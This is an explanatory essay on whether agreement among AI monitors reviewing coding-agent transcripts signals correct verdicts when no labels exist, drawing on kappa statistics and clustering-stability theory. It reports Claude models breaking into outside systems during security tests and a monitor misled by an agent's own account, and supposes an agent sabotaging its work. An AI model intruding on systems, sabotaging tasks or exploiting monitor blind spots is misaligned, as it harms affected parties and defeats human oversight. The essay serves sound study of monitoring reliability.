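# Agreement among AI monitors as evidence of correct behaviour when there are no labels

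## What are AI monitors, and why is there often nothing to check them against?

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads another AI system's output or actions and gives a verdict on them, usually "pass" or "flag". Developers use monitors because the monitored systems produce far more text and code than people can read. Often several monitors review the same work, and if they agree, their operators may take this as a sign that the verdict is right and that the system is behaving correctly. But the operators seldom have the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on each item, established independently of the monitors. Without it, they can measure how often the monitors agree but not how often their verdicts are right.

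In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) calls the belief that agreement signals correctness pervasive, and tests a simple version of it on questions with an answer key. Computer science students put each exam question to OpenAI models fifty times, and Ding compared how often the fifty answers matched with whether the most common answer was right. Agreement and correctness were positively correlated in every comparison, but weakly, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match in ordering). On graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, matched, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. Operators of monitors cannot make this comparison because they have no answer key.

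The clearest example of AI monitoring is the monitoring of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software over many steps with little supervision. Each run leaves a transcript of what the agent read, wrote and did. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes offline monitoring, in which separate models review these transcripts afterwards, and human reviewers look at whatever the models flag and decide how to respond. GovAI knew of only two companies that had published anything about their monitoring systems, OpenAI and Anthropic.

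Anthropic's monitoring is the better documented. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), in April the company was using two monitors, both built on Claude Opus 4.6, to check its own staff's use of agents. One monitor read only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and it read all of this output for the most common agent tools. The other also read the prompts. It covered a 25% sample of the exchanges in which those tools took actions, much smaller samples of other traffic, and everything the output-only monitor had flagged. Each monitor flagged about 1% of what it read. Further filters discarded most of the flags, and researchers read roughly 50 transcripts a week. The pipeline did not send a person anything that neither monitor had flagged. The company's results table marks a lower flag rate on ordinary traffic as better, which assumes that nearly all of that traffic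 is harmless.

### Why the labels are missing

There are too many transcripts for people to read them all. After four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A crude scan for signs of internet access cut these to 9.2 million, which Claude then read. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of errors in industrial AI agents, human reviewers needed about 8 to 12 minutes per transcript. At ten minutes each, 9.2 million transcripts would take some 1.5 million hours, or more than 750 working years. Models are much cheaper than human reviewers. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, had 16 models score 2,904 coding transcripts for severity. The single models it recommended cost between 4 and 42 cents per grade. At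 those prices, grading 100,000 transcripts would cost $4,000 to $42,000, while a person would need about eight working years to review them.

Researchers who want human labels therefore tend to have a model draft them first. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 transcripts of coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total, and reports that labelling them by hand alone would have been prohibitively expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then checked each failed run and decided the final labels. The two people agreed closely, but both had started from the same draft, so it is hard to know how much of their agreement came from the draft.

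Paying people to label transcripts would not settle the matter, because people who read the same transcript often disagree about it, and how much they disagree depends on the question. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students agreed on whether an agent had completed its task in 89% to 99% of runs. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark, three students with a background in agent safety classified 50 unsafe transcripts. They matched the final, audited labels 80% to 88% of the time on what harm had resulted, but only 60% to 72% on how the agent had failed. Agreement was worse still on when someone should step in, which is close to what a monitor has to decide. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators applied one rubric to the same 56 agent actions. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 of them, and there was no action that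 all three flagged.

Long transcripts are also hard for people to grade. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a method for reviewing coding agents, describes grading long runs against a multi-page rubric as exhausting and error-prone. In informal trials, a model seemed to agree with the annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other. Some behaviour is hard to judge even for specialists with plenty of time. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours each. In July 2026 the company said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation. After studying the same runs more closely, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards the simulation story despite considerable evidence against it. The company also found that its monitors of agents' reasoning would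 have missed the most serious case, because the agent's own account led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

A human label is also a judgement, and it can be wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers vetting training tasks dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer than they should have been.

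Developers have found partial substitutes for labels. They can plant staged attacks among the transcripts and count how many the monitors flag, though GovAI points out that the count is informative only if the staged attacks resemble real ones. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Apollo Research inserted known failures into real coding sessions and had a more elaborate chain of models, which knew about the insertions, set the reference scores. Apollo acknowledges that this is circular, because a model scores well by agreeing with other models. The scores from two of its strongest graders, both made by Anthropic, correlated more closely with each other (a rank correlation of 0.93) than any grader's scores did with the reference (0.90 at best). Corrada-Emmanuel (2025),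 in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, calls this the problem of infinite monitoring chains, because whatever checks a monitor also needs checking.

### Three conclusions people draw from agreement

Someone who cites agreement among monitors may be claiming that the verdict on a particular transcript is right, that the monitors are accurate and can therefore be trusted on other transcripts too, or that the watched system behaves well.

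Even when monitors agree perfectly, one of these conclusions can be true while another is false. Two faultless monitors would agree on every transcript of an agent that sabotaged half its work. Their verdicts would be right, but the agent would be dangerous. Two broken monitors that passed everything would also agree on every transcript. If the agent happened never to misbehave, their verdicts would all be right, but the monitors would be worthless because they would miss any misbehaviour that began later.

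### A worked example

Suppose a company collects 100,000 transcripts from its coding agents, and the agent misbehaved in 1,000 of them. The base rate, the share of items with real misbehaviour, is 1%. Three monitors read every transcript. Each flags 800 of the 1,000 bad transcripts, a hit rate of 80%, and wrongly flags 1,980 of the 99,000 good ones, a false-flag rate of 2%. The company sees 2,780 flags from each monitor and does not know which are correct. These numbers are invented but plausible. Anthropic's output-only monitor flagged 72% of a set of synthetic outputs in which a model played a misaligned character, and 1.2% of ordinary traffic.

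Take two of the three monitors, and suppose that their errors are independent. On a bad transcript, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and the same goes for false flags on good transcripts. Multiplying the rates gives the expected counts, here rounded:

| | Bad transcripts | Good transcripts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 640 | 40 | 680 |
| Both pass | 40 | 95,080 | 95,120 |
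| They differ | 320 | 3,881 | 4,201 |

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the monitors give the same verdict. Here the rate is (680 + 95,120) / 100,000, or 95.8%.

Most of that is cheap. Each monitor passes 97.22% of all transcripts, so two monitors that flagged at random, at the same rate and without reading a word, would both pass 94.52% of them and both flag 0.08%. They would agree 94.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes this into account:

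kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. For the two monitors, kappa is (0.9580 − 0.9459) / (1 − 0.9459), or about 0.22.

If both monitors break and pass every transcript, they agree 100% of the time. Chance agreement is also 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) could not report kappa for one label because neither the human annotator nor the model ever used it. If only one monitor breaks, its agreement with the working monitor rises from 95.8% to 97.2%, while kappa drops to zero. The broken monitor also has higher accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. It scores 99%, because 99% of the transcripts are good and it passes them all, while the working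 monitor scores 97.8%.

The same effect appears among the human annotators who disagreed about when to step in. Two of them never flagged the same action. By the published counts, they still agreed on 35 of the 56 actions (62.5%) because both left most actions unflagged, but their kappa was −0.18. Percentage agreement and kappa can also rank results differently when agreement is high. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, the students agreed on 97.7% of one agent's runs with a kappa of 0.88, and on 98.6% of another's with a kappa of 0.86.

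Kappa can also mislead. Two monitors that each catch four in five bad transcripts have a kappa of only 0.22 here, because misbehaviour is rare and false flags outnumber correct ones. A high kappa doesn't show that monitors are good either. If the second monitor were an exact copy of the first, kappa would be 1, and both would miss the same 200 bad transcripts.

### Reliability and validity

People who design psychological tests distinguish reliability, which is getting the same answer again, from validity, which is getting the right answer to the intended question. Agreement rates and kappa measure reliability, and they are attractive because they need no answer key. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this distinction in two steps. The first tests whether a model used as a judge gives consistent scores when the wording of its instructions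 varies, which requires no human labels. If the judge passes, the second step compares it with human judgement.

A judge can look excellent on a test of consistency and still miss changes in substance. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on two kinds of edits. Some changed only a text's style, and a good judge should ignore them. Others changed the substance of a text's claims, in a direction that human annotators had confirmed, and a good judge should respond to them. Across seven judges and four subject areas, the score was 0.945 for steadiness under changes of style and 0.319 for responding to changes of substance. The judges detected when a claim had become broader but largely missed when a claim had become more strongly committed.

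Adding more judges does not help if they answer the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a system of several AI agents working together. The aim was to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the judge counted any statement that was incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake was blamed for it. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored their labels in the same way. The judges agreed because they shared a question, and a better model given the same question would have agreed too.

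Statisticians faced the same problem earlier in cluster analysis. A clustering algorithm divides unlabelled data points into groups, for instance patients by the activity of their genes. There is usually no list of true groups to check the result against, so statisticians tested reliability instead. They varied the data or the algorithm's starting point, ran the algorithm again, and trusted a grouping more if it kept appearing, a property they call stability. Other researchers then worked out mathematically when a stable grouping is wrong. Agreement among monitors is also a substitute for missing labels, so the clustering results are a natural place to look for ways it can fail.

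## How does stability testing of clusters work?

### K-means and the number of clusters

A stability test can use any clustering algorithm, but most of the theory concerns K-means. This algorithm divides data points into K groups, where the user chooses K, and represents each group by a centre. It looks for the centres c₁ to c_K that make the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre as small as possible. For n points X₁ to Xₙ, the quantity to minimise is

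Q = (1/n) × Σᵢ minₖ ‖Xᵢ − cₖ‖²

K-means starts from K initial centres, often chosen at random. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps. Each step lowers Q or leaves it unchanged, so the loop eventually stops. It may stop at a grouping that neither step can improve even though a better one exists, so different starting centres can lead to different results.

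Q doesn't help much in choosing K, because adding centres always allows a lower Q, down to zero when every point has its own centre. People often plot a measure like Q against K and look for an "elbow" where the curve flattens. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call this practice statistical folklore in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*.

Stability is another way to choose the number of clusters, K. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, illustrates it with four similar blobs of points arranged in a square. With K = 2, the algorithm can cut the square into top and bottom or into left and right. Both cuts are about equally good, so the choice depends on the sample, and repeated samples give very different results. With K = 5, the algorithm has to split one of the blobs, and which one it splits also depends on the sample. With K = 4, it finds the four blobs every time, apart from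 a few stray points. Choosing the most stable result therefore gives K = 4 without using any true labels.

Levine and Domany, in *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity*, imagine a scientist who measures the weight and shade of the mice in her lab, finds two clusters, and concludes that there are two types of mice. The gap between the clusters may be an accident of which mice she measured. If so, other batches of mice would probably not show it. Like most users, she has only one sample, so she has to imitate other batches by resampling her data.

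### The procedure

For each candidate K, the user goes through four steps:

1. Make several altered copies of the data, for instance by drawing random subsamples, adding noise to the points, or projecting data with many measurements onto a few random directions.
2. Cluster each copy into K groups with the same algorithm.
3. Measure the distance between the clusterings of each pair of copies.
4. Average these distances.

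In the simplest version, the user then chooses the K with the lowest average. The average estimates the algorithm's instability, which von Luxburg defines as

Instab(K, n) = E[ d( C_K(S), C_K(S′) ) ]

Here S and S′ are two independent samples of n points from the same source, C_K(S) is the clustering of S into K groups, d is a distance between clusterings, and E is the average over all such pairs of samples.

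Altering the data too much, with heavy noise or very small subsamples, can destroy the groups that the user hopes to find. If the copies are almost identical, the algorithm gives the same answer every time and the result is trivially stable. Von Luxburg notes that the right balance is hard to find in practice.

Some clusterings are stable whatever the data. An algorithm that always puts all the points in one cluster, or each point in its own, gives the same result on every copy of the data. Levine and Domany found that both extremes score as highly stable, and they exclude them by hand. Similarly, the two broken monitors that passed every transcript would agree on any set of transcripts.

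### Comparing two clusterings

Cluster labels are arbitrary names, so one run's cluster 1 may be another run's cluster 3. Suppose that two runs divide six points into three clusters:

| Point | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Run B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The labels differ on all six points, yet both runs put a with b and c with d. The minimal matching distance removes this false disagreement. It tries every way of renaming one run's clusters and keeps the one that leaves the fewest mismatches:

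d(A, B) = min over renamings π of (1/n) × (number of points where A's label ≠ π(B's label))

Renaming B's cluster 3 to 1, cluster 1 to 2 and cluster 2 to 3 turns run B into 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, which differs from run A only at e. The other five ways of matching the labels leave three to six mismatches, so the distance is 1/6. Ten clusters can be renamed in more than 3.6 million ways, but a standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, finds the best one without trying them all. Comparing monitors does not require this step, because "pass" and "flag" mean the same thing whichever monitor gives the verdict.

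Other measures avoid renaming by looking at pairs of points. Six points form 15 pairs. Run A joins three of these pairs, meaning it puts both points in the same cluster, and run B joins four. Two of the pairs are joined by both runs (a with b, c with d) and ten by neither, so the runs agree on 12 of the 15, or 80%. The Jaccard coefficient leaves out the ten and divides the two pairs that both runs join by the five that at least one joins, giving 40%. *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data* (Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon, 2002) points out that the pairs that neither run joins usually dominate the simple agreement score and narrow its range. Transcripts that both monitors pass have the same effect on the monitors' agreement rate. The two independent monitors in the worked example have a high agreement rate, but they both flag only 14% of the transcripts that at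 least one of them flags.

### Correcting for chance

Instability tends to rise with the number of clusters, K, even when the data have no clusters. Two random labellings of many points disagree on about 1 − 1/K of the points after the best renaming of labels, which is 50% for two clusters and 90% for ten. An instability of 0.2 is therefore 40% of the chance level at K = 2 but 22% at K = 10. Choosing the K with the lowest raw instability would bias the choice towards small values.

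Researchers divide the observed instability by the level expected by chance, which they estimate in two ways. They can shuffle the labels among the points within each clustering and compute the instability again. Or they can generate data without clusters, cluster those data, and measure the instability of the results. To generate such data, they can spread points evenly over the same region as the real data, or shuffle the values of each measurement separately among the real points, which preserves the range of each measurement but breaks the links between them.

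Cohen's kappa corrects for the average agreement two monitors would have if an operator shuffled one monitor's verdicts among the transcripts. Data without clusters provide a stricter baseline, because a clustering algorithm may split even structureless data in the same place every time. Kappa does not correct for similar tendencies that monitors share, such as flagging long transcripts regardless of their content.

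It is less clear how much normalisation matters in practice. In 2010 von Luxburg knew of no convincing study comparing the many versions of the procedure, and in her experience normalisation often made no difference.

### Varying the data

Levine and Domany compare the clustering of each subsample with that of the full data. Ben-Hur and colleagues compare pairs of overlapping subsamples on the points they share. They draw 100 pairs for each number of clusters, K, and look at the whole spread of similarities because they had found the average insufficient in several practical cases. They choose the largest K for which most similarities are still close to 1, since smaller values can also be stable. In their own data with four asymmetrically arranged blobs, K = 2 and K = 3 gave stable results too.

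Ben-Hur and colleagues also tried the method on 208 yeast genes from five known functional classes. Two of the classes overlapped strongly, and the stable clustering merged them. With those two counted as one class, the clustering had a similarity of 0.97 with the known classes. On points spread evenly through a cube, no value of K stood out, correctly indicating that the data had no clusters.

Lange, Braun and colleagues, in *Stability-Based Model Selection*, object to overlapping subsamples because shared points can make results look more stable than they are. They instead split the data into two halves and cluster each. They then train a classifier on one half's clusters, use it to predict labels for the other half, and count how often the predictions differ from that half's own clusters. On tissue samples from 72 leukaemia patients, the most stable clustering had three groups, which matched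 the three known types of leukaemia for 66 of the samples.

*Stability-Based Model Selection* also explains how such a comparison could limit a classifier's error if there were labels. If classifier A is wrong on 5% of a set of items and classifier B disagrees with A on 3%, B can be wrong on at most 8%, because wherever B is wrong, it either disagrees with A or repeats A's error. Without labels, A's error rate is unknown, so the 3% disagreement puts no limit on B's errors. *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions*, which develops the method further, therefore interprets instability as a classifier's risk of error with respect to labels that the clustering algorithm itself produced.

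Tibshirani and Walther also cluster two separate sets of points, a training set and a test set, but they score the worst cluster instead of the average. If there are ten true clusters and K is 11, nine clusters may come out the same every time while the tenth is split differently. The average similarity is then about 0.9, which looks stable. Their measure, prediction strength, avoids this:

ps(K) = min over test clusters of (share of the cluster's pairs that the training centres also put together)

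The prediction strength method selects the largest number of clusters, K, with a prediction strength above a threshold of 0.8 to 0.9. In simulations with 50 data sets of each kind, this rule with K-means found the right number every time for three clusters in 1,000 dimensions, where the best competing method succeeded 26 times. On four overlapping clusters it was right once and usually reported a single cluster. On two long, thin clusters it was right 27 times and reported four clusters 19 times, because K-means tends to split long clusters into rounder pieces. Stability was a good guide to the true number of clusters when they were well separated and had the shape that the algorithm tends to produce.

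Tibshirani and Walther also examined which errors this kind of comparison can detect. A clustering can separate pairs of points that belong together or join pairs that belong apart. When they used the test set's clustering in place of the true groups, they could estimate the wrongly separated pairs reasonably well. Their estimate of the wrongly joined pairs was poor when K was too small, because if both clusterings merge the same two groups, comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. They therefore estimated only the wrongly separated pairs instead of the total error.

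Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, keep a separate score for every pair of items. They cluster many subsamples and record the results in a consensus matrix:

M(i, j) = (runs in which i and j share a cluster) / (runs that include both i and j)

If two patients both appear in 400 runs and share a cluster in 380 of them, their entry is 0.95. If every run gives the same grouping, all the entries are 0 or 1. The average of an item's entries with the other members of its cluster shows how firmly it belongs there, so the method can identify doubtful items within a stable clustering. To choose K, the user looks at how the entries are distributed between 0 and 1 and takes the K beyond which the area under the cumulative curve barely grows (Utro 2011, *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era*). Monti and colleagues acknowledge that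 trusting stable results more is an assumption. They add that methods of this kind do not model how the data arose, so the significance of a result is hard to judge rigorously and tests on real data are more important.

### Varying the algorithm

All of these methods rerun one algorithm, much as Ding put the same question to one model fifty times. A panel of different monitors is more like a cluster ensemble, in which several algorithms, or several versions of one, cluster the same items and a further procedure combines their results. Strehl and Ghosh (2002) developed the idea in *Cluster Ensembles* after working with an online retailer that already had several customer segmentations, many from outside experts or companies with proprietary methods. Their combining procedure therefore uses only the cluster labels, without the original data or algorithms. It looks for the clustering that shares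 the most information, on average, with the original clusterings. One of their methods averages the matrices that record which items each algorithm grouped together, then clusters the items again using those averages.

*Consensus clustering and functional interpretation of gene-expression data* (Swift, Tucker and colleagues, 2004) applied four algorithms to the same genes and counted how many put each pair of genes together. Under a strict rule, genes joined a group only if all four algorithms agreed. It placed about 80% of the items in a control data set with repeated measurements, but only 25% of those in data from lymphoma patients. Because one poor algorithm could exclude a gene, the paper added a looser rule that rewards groupings on which more than two algorithms agree and penalises those on which fewer do. It also measured agreement between the algorithms with a version of kappa. Agreement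 was high on artificial data, but no pair of algorithms scored better than "fair" on the lymphoma data. The algorithms were the same throughout, so high agreement on tidy test data is weak evidence that they will agree on real data.

Comparing different algorithms can reveal their mistakes. *Merged consensus clustering to assess and improve class discovery with microarray data* (Simpson, Armstrong and Jarman, 2010) describes a test on simulated genes with four patterns of activity, with noisy extra cases added. One algorithm merged two of the patterns, while another kept all four apart. Averaging the two algorithms' consensus matrices sharply lowered the merged cluster's score. The combined matrix indicated the correct number of clusters, whereas the algorithm that had merged the patterns indicated five on its own.

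Strehl and Ghosh tested how much error an ensemble can tolerate. They divided 400 objects into ten groups at random, made eight copies of the labelling, and replaced a share of the labels in each copy with random ones. Their best method recovered the original labelling with up to a quarter of the labels replaced. As long as less than half were replaced, the combining methods ranked in essentially the same order whether they were judged by agreement with the eight copies or with the original labelling. Strehl and Ghosh concluded that agreement is a suitable guide when the truth is unavailable. But they had added the errors to each copy independently. With a quarter of the labels replaced, an object had a wrong label in about two of the eight copies on average, and those wrong labels seldom matched. If all eight copies had contained the same wrong label, a method that used only the labels could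 not have corrected it.

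## When is a stable clustering wrong?

Stability testing works well on the four blobs in a square because a wrong number of clusters, K, forces the algorithm to choose arbitrarily. But if the square is a little wider than it is tall, cutting it into left and right is better than cutting it into top and bottom, so the choice at K = 2 is no longer arbitrary. Given enough data, an algorithm that finds the best cut will choose left and right every time, so the clustering is stable even though there are four blobs.

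### With enough data, a wrong K can be stable

In 2006, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, proved that this happens very generally. Their theorem covers algorithms that, like K-means, minimise an objective. It makes two assumptions. As the sample grows, the cost of the algorithm's clustering, measured on the whole population behind the sample, must approach the lowest possible cost. And for the chosen K, one clustering of the population, C*, must be the only best one, so that any clustering with nearly the same cost is nearly identical to C*. The instability for samples of n points then shrinks to zero:

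Instab(K, n) → 0 as n → ∞

The proof takes four steps:

1. Pick a small distance η. Because C* is the only best clustering, there is a margin ε such that every clustering that costs less than ε above the minimum lies within η of C*.
2. Pick a small probability δ. If the sample is large enough, the algorithm's clustering falls within that margin with a probability above 1 − δ.
3. When this happens for two samples, both clusterings lie within η of C*, so they are at most 2η apart.
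4. Each sample fails to meet the margin with a probability below δ, and no distance exceeds 1, so failures add at most 2δ to the average distance. The instability is therefore at most 2(η + δ), which can be as small as one likes.

This argument does not depend on the true number of groups. K matters only because it determines whether there is one best clustering or several.

Points spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, have no clusters. Yet for every K, K-means has exactly one best solution, which cuts the interval into K equal lengths. With enough data, the clustering is therefore stable for any K.

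Ben-David and colleagues' other main example has two groups. Half of the points lie evenly between 0 and 4, and half between 12 and 16. With K = 3, K-means has to split one of the groups. It can place the centres at 2, 13 and 15 or at 1, 3 and 14, and these solutions are equally good, with an average squared distance of 0.83 from each point to its nearest centre. Half of all pairs of samples lead to different solutions, which disagree on half of the points even when the clusters are matched as well as possible. The instability therefore stays at about 0.25 however large the samples are, and is correctly counted as evidence against K = 3.

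Now suppose that the left interval holds 49% of the points and the right interval 51%. Splitting the heavier interval costs 0.823 and splitting the lighter one costs 0.843, so only one best solution remains and K = 3 becomes stable. The costs are so close that the change shows only in large samples. A normal approximation gives these chances:

| Points per sample | K-means splits the lighter interval | Two samples split different intervals |
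|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 0.002% | 0.003% |

There are still two groups, so K = 3 is still wrong. More data normally makes a statistical test more trustworthy, but here it has removed the warning.

An algorithm that ignores its data, for instance by always cutting the number line at 7, is perfectly stable too.

The 2006 paper also shows that the algorithm stays unstable, however large the sample, if the data have a symmetry that turns each best clustering into a different one, as reflection does for the two equal intervals. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that any tie between best solutions has this effect. A year later, *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, by Ben-David, Pál and Simon, settled the question for K-means by showing that its stability in large samples depends entirely on the number of optimal solutions. Exact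 ties are rare in real data because they usually require perfect symmetry. Ben-David and colleagues therefore concluded that stability is not a suitable tool for choosing K.

### Some clusterings become stable faster than others

This was puzzling because stability tests had often worked in practice. Shamir and Tishby, in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples* (2007), accepted the theorem but pointed out that instability can shrink to zero for every K but do so faster for some values than others. If so, comparing values of K is still informative even when all the instabilities are tiny.

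Instability shrinks as the sample grows because the cluster boundaries move less. In samples of n points, the positions of the centres and the boundaries between clusters typically vary by an amount proportional to 1/√n. A point changes cluster when a boundary moves past it, so the number of points that change depends on how densely the data lie near the boundaries. Multiplying the instability by √n cancels the shrinkage and leaves a number that reflects mainly this density.

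For the two unequal intervals, K = 2 puts the boundary near 8, in the empty gap, so no points change cluster when it moves. With K = 3, a boundary runs through the middle of the heavier interval, and the clusterings from two samples of a million points each differ on about 230 points in a million. That instability of 0.00023 looks like perfect stability, but multiplying it by √n gives 0.23, against zero for K = 2. After rescaling, K = 2 is correctly the more stable choice, although the theorem seemed to rule out a right answer.

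Shamir and Tishby proved a similar result for three bell-shaped groups on a line, with two thirds of the points in one group and a sixth in each of the others. When neighbouring groups are eight standard deviations apart, their bounds show that the rescaled instability in large samples is at least 0.019 for K = 2, at most 0.0004 for K = 3 and at least 0.4 for K = 4. In simulations with 32 to about four million points, K = 3 did not become harder to identify as the samples grew.

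Shamir and Tishby, in *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering* (2008), extended the analysis to K-means on almost any smooth distribution. The rescaled distance between clusterings converges to a distribution that depends on K. This distance tends to be larger when boundaries run through dense regions, when the points within clusters are widely spread, and when the best solution is only slightly better than nearby solutions. All three can be signs of a poor fit, which helps explain why stability tests work at all.

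But the result is about finding the most stable K, and Shamir and Tishby stress that this K may not be good in any other sense. One of their simulations has three distinct groups, two close together and one farther away, and K = 2 is the most stable choice. They do not consider two clusters unreasonable, since the data form a hierarchy, but someone looking for the finer groups would miss them. Ben-Hur and colleagues' rule of taking the largest K that is still stable offers some protection against this.

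Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008), in *Relating clustering stability to properties of cluster boundaries*, proved that instability cannot much exceed the share of points in a narrow strip around the boundaries of the best clustering. High instability is therefore good evidence that a boundary runs through a dense region. Low instability is weaker evidence that the boundaries run through gaps, because a boundary can cross a dense region and barely move if the centres vary only in a direction parallel to it. Von Luxburg considers such cases artificial and expects them to be rare in practice.

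Users also cannot tell from the limit results how many points are enough. For any sample size, Shamir and Tishby can construct a data source that looks unstable at some larger size, where the clusterings disagree substantially for at least a third of the pairs of samples, even though the disagreement eventually vanishes. Ben-David and von Luxburg likewise found that, without strong assumptions about the data, no general guarantee can bound the gap between the instability in a finite sample and its true value.

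### Jittering and jumping

In 2010, von Luxburg called the negative half of the theorem she had helped to prove "essentially an artifact" of an idealised algorithm. The theorem assumes that the algorithm always finds the best solution, but k-means in practice may miss it, depending on its starting centres.

Von Luxburg distinguishes two sources of instability, jittering and jumping. In jittering, every run finds essentially the same solution, but the boundaries shift slightly from sample to sample. Shamir and Tishby's rescaling measures this. In jumping, runs end in quite different solutions, such as splitting the left group in one run and the right group in the next. She suspects that jumping has the larger effect on stability scores, because it usually moves many more points. People also had jumping in mind when they first expected a wrong K to be unstable.

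Jumping can show that K is too large even without an exact tie. If the groups are far apart and each contains at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the groups where they started. With two groups and three centres, one group has two centres and K-means splits it, and the random start determines which group that is. Von Luxburg and two colleagues proved this for two well-separated bell-shaped groups on a line, using a starting procedure that places at least one centre in each group. In that case, K-means almost always finds the two groups when K = 2, but when K = 3 it splits one group in about half of the runs and the other group in the rest.

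The argument fails when K is too small, because centres then leave the groups where they started and often end up between several of them. Von Luxburg gives an example with three round groups, two on the left and one at the upper right. The upper two are 10 units apart and the left two are 14 units apart. With K = 2 and groups of equal size, K-means nearly always merges the upper two, so the wrong K looks stable. If the upper right group holds 60% of the points and the others 20% each, K-means sometimes merges the upper two and sometimes the left two, so the wrong K looks unstable.

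With equal groups, merging the upper two adds 16.7 to the average squared distance, and merging the left two adds 32.7. With unequal groups, the increases are 15 and 19.6. Merging the upper two is the best solution in both cases, so an algorithm that always found the best solution would be stable in both. K-means is unstable with unequal groups because it jumps between the two solutions depending on its random start.

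Von Luxburg therefore concludes that too many clusters tend to make the result unstable and the right number tends to make it stable, but too few can do either, depending on details of the data. A stable result gives some reassurance that the algorithm has not split a real group, but much less that it has not merged two. The conclusion applies only when the groups are well separated, have shapes that suit K-means, and number about ten at most. The proofs about jumping cover only simple cases, and von Luxburg expects the results to hold more widely but has not shown this.

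*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) disputes how much jumping happens in practice. Careful users run K-means many times on the same data and keep the best result. They also start it with K-means++, which tends to spread the initial centres apart. Both habits bring K-means closer to the idealised algorithm, and the paper's experiments seldom showed jumping when K was too large. Improving the algorithm can therefore make the stability test less informative, because K-means then finds the best solution for a wrong K more consistently and the test has to rely more on jittering.

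### When resampling changes too little

Jittering is hard to detect if the test barely disturbs the data. Mourer and colleagues show this with two long, parallel clouds of points. K-means with K = 2 separates the clouds almost perfectly, while other values of K put boundaries through their densest parts. Yet Lange and colleagues' method, which clusters two halves of the data separately, selected K = 4, with K = 6 second. Ben-Hur and colleagues' method, which compares overlapping subsamples, selected K = 6, with K = 4 second. Changing the starting procedure made no difference.

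Mourer and colleagues attribute the failure to the clustering barely changing between subsamples. Each K had one best solution, so K-means did not switch between different solutions. With so many points, each subsample also closely resembled the full data, and the cluster boundaries hardly moved. When they instead added random noise to the position of every point, points near the boundaries changed clusters and K = 2 was the only stable choice.

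The analyst still has to decide how much noise to add. Enough noise will merge groups that lie close together, so the amount partly defines what counts as a separate cluster. Mourer and colleagues avoid choosing a single level by gradually increasing the noise until the data no longer appear to have any clusters, and comparing different numbers of clusters (K) across those levels.

They also try to detect when K is too small, which ordinary stability cannot do reliably. After clustering the data, they cluster each cluster again. If a cluster really contains two groups, this second division will be stable, which suggests that the first one was too coarse. Their score is

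score = stability of the clustering − average stability of further divisions within its clusters

In an example with three groups, two of them close together, clusterings with K = 1, 2 and 3 were all perfectly stable under moderate noise. The clusters for K = 1 and K = 2 could be stably divided further, but those for K = 3 could not, so the score correctly selected three.

On 73 artificial data sets clustered with K-means, versions of this score found the true number of clusters in 48 to 56 cases. Lange and colleagues' method found it in 45 and Ben-Hur and colleagues' method in 20. A measure that compares distances within and between clusters, without testing stability, found it in 53. Adding noise and looking inside the clusters clearly improves on older stability tests, but it does not make stability much better than other ways of choosing the number of clusters.

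A method can also find the true number of clusters without finding the true clusters. One of the data sets has a large group and three smaller ones. With K = 4, K-means splits the large group and leaves two of the small ones merged, because this gives a lower average squared distance than separating those two. Both older stability methods chose K = 4, which counted as a success in the benchmark. But this clustering matched the true groups worst of those with two to five clusters. It scored 0.58 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the clustering with K = 3 scored 0.92.

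The algorithm was biased toward groups of similar spread on every sample, so repeating it could not reveal the mistake. Von Luxburg thinks stability-based selection fails whenever the true groups have shapes that K-means cannot represent, such as very long or curved ones. She adds that the exact K matters less in such cases, because K-means will have to split each group into several round pieces anyway.

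### Stable clusters in data that have none

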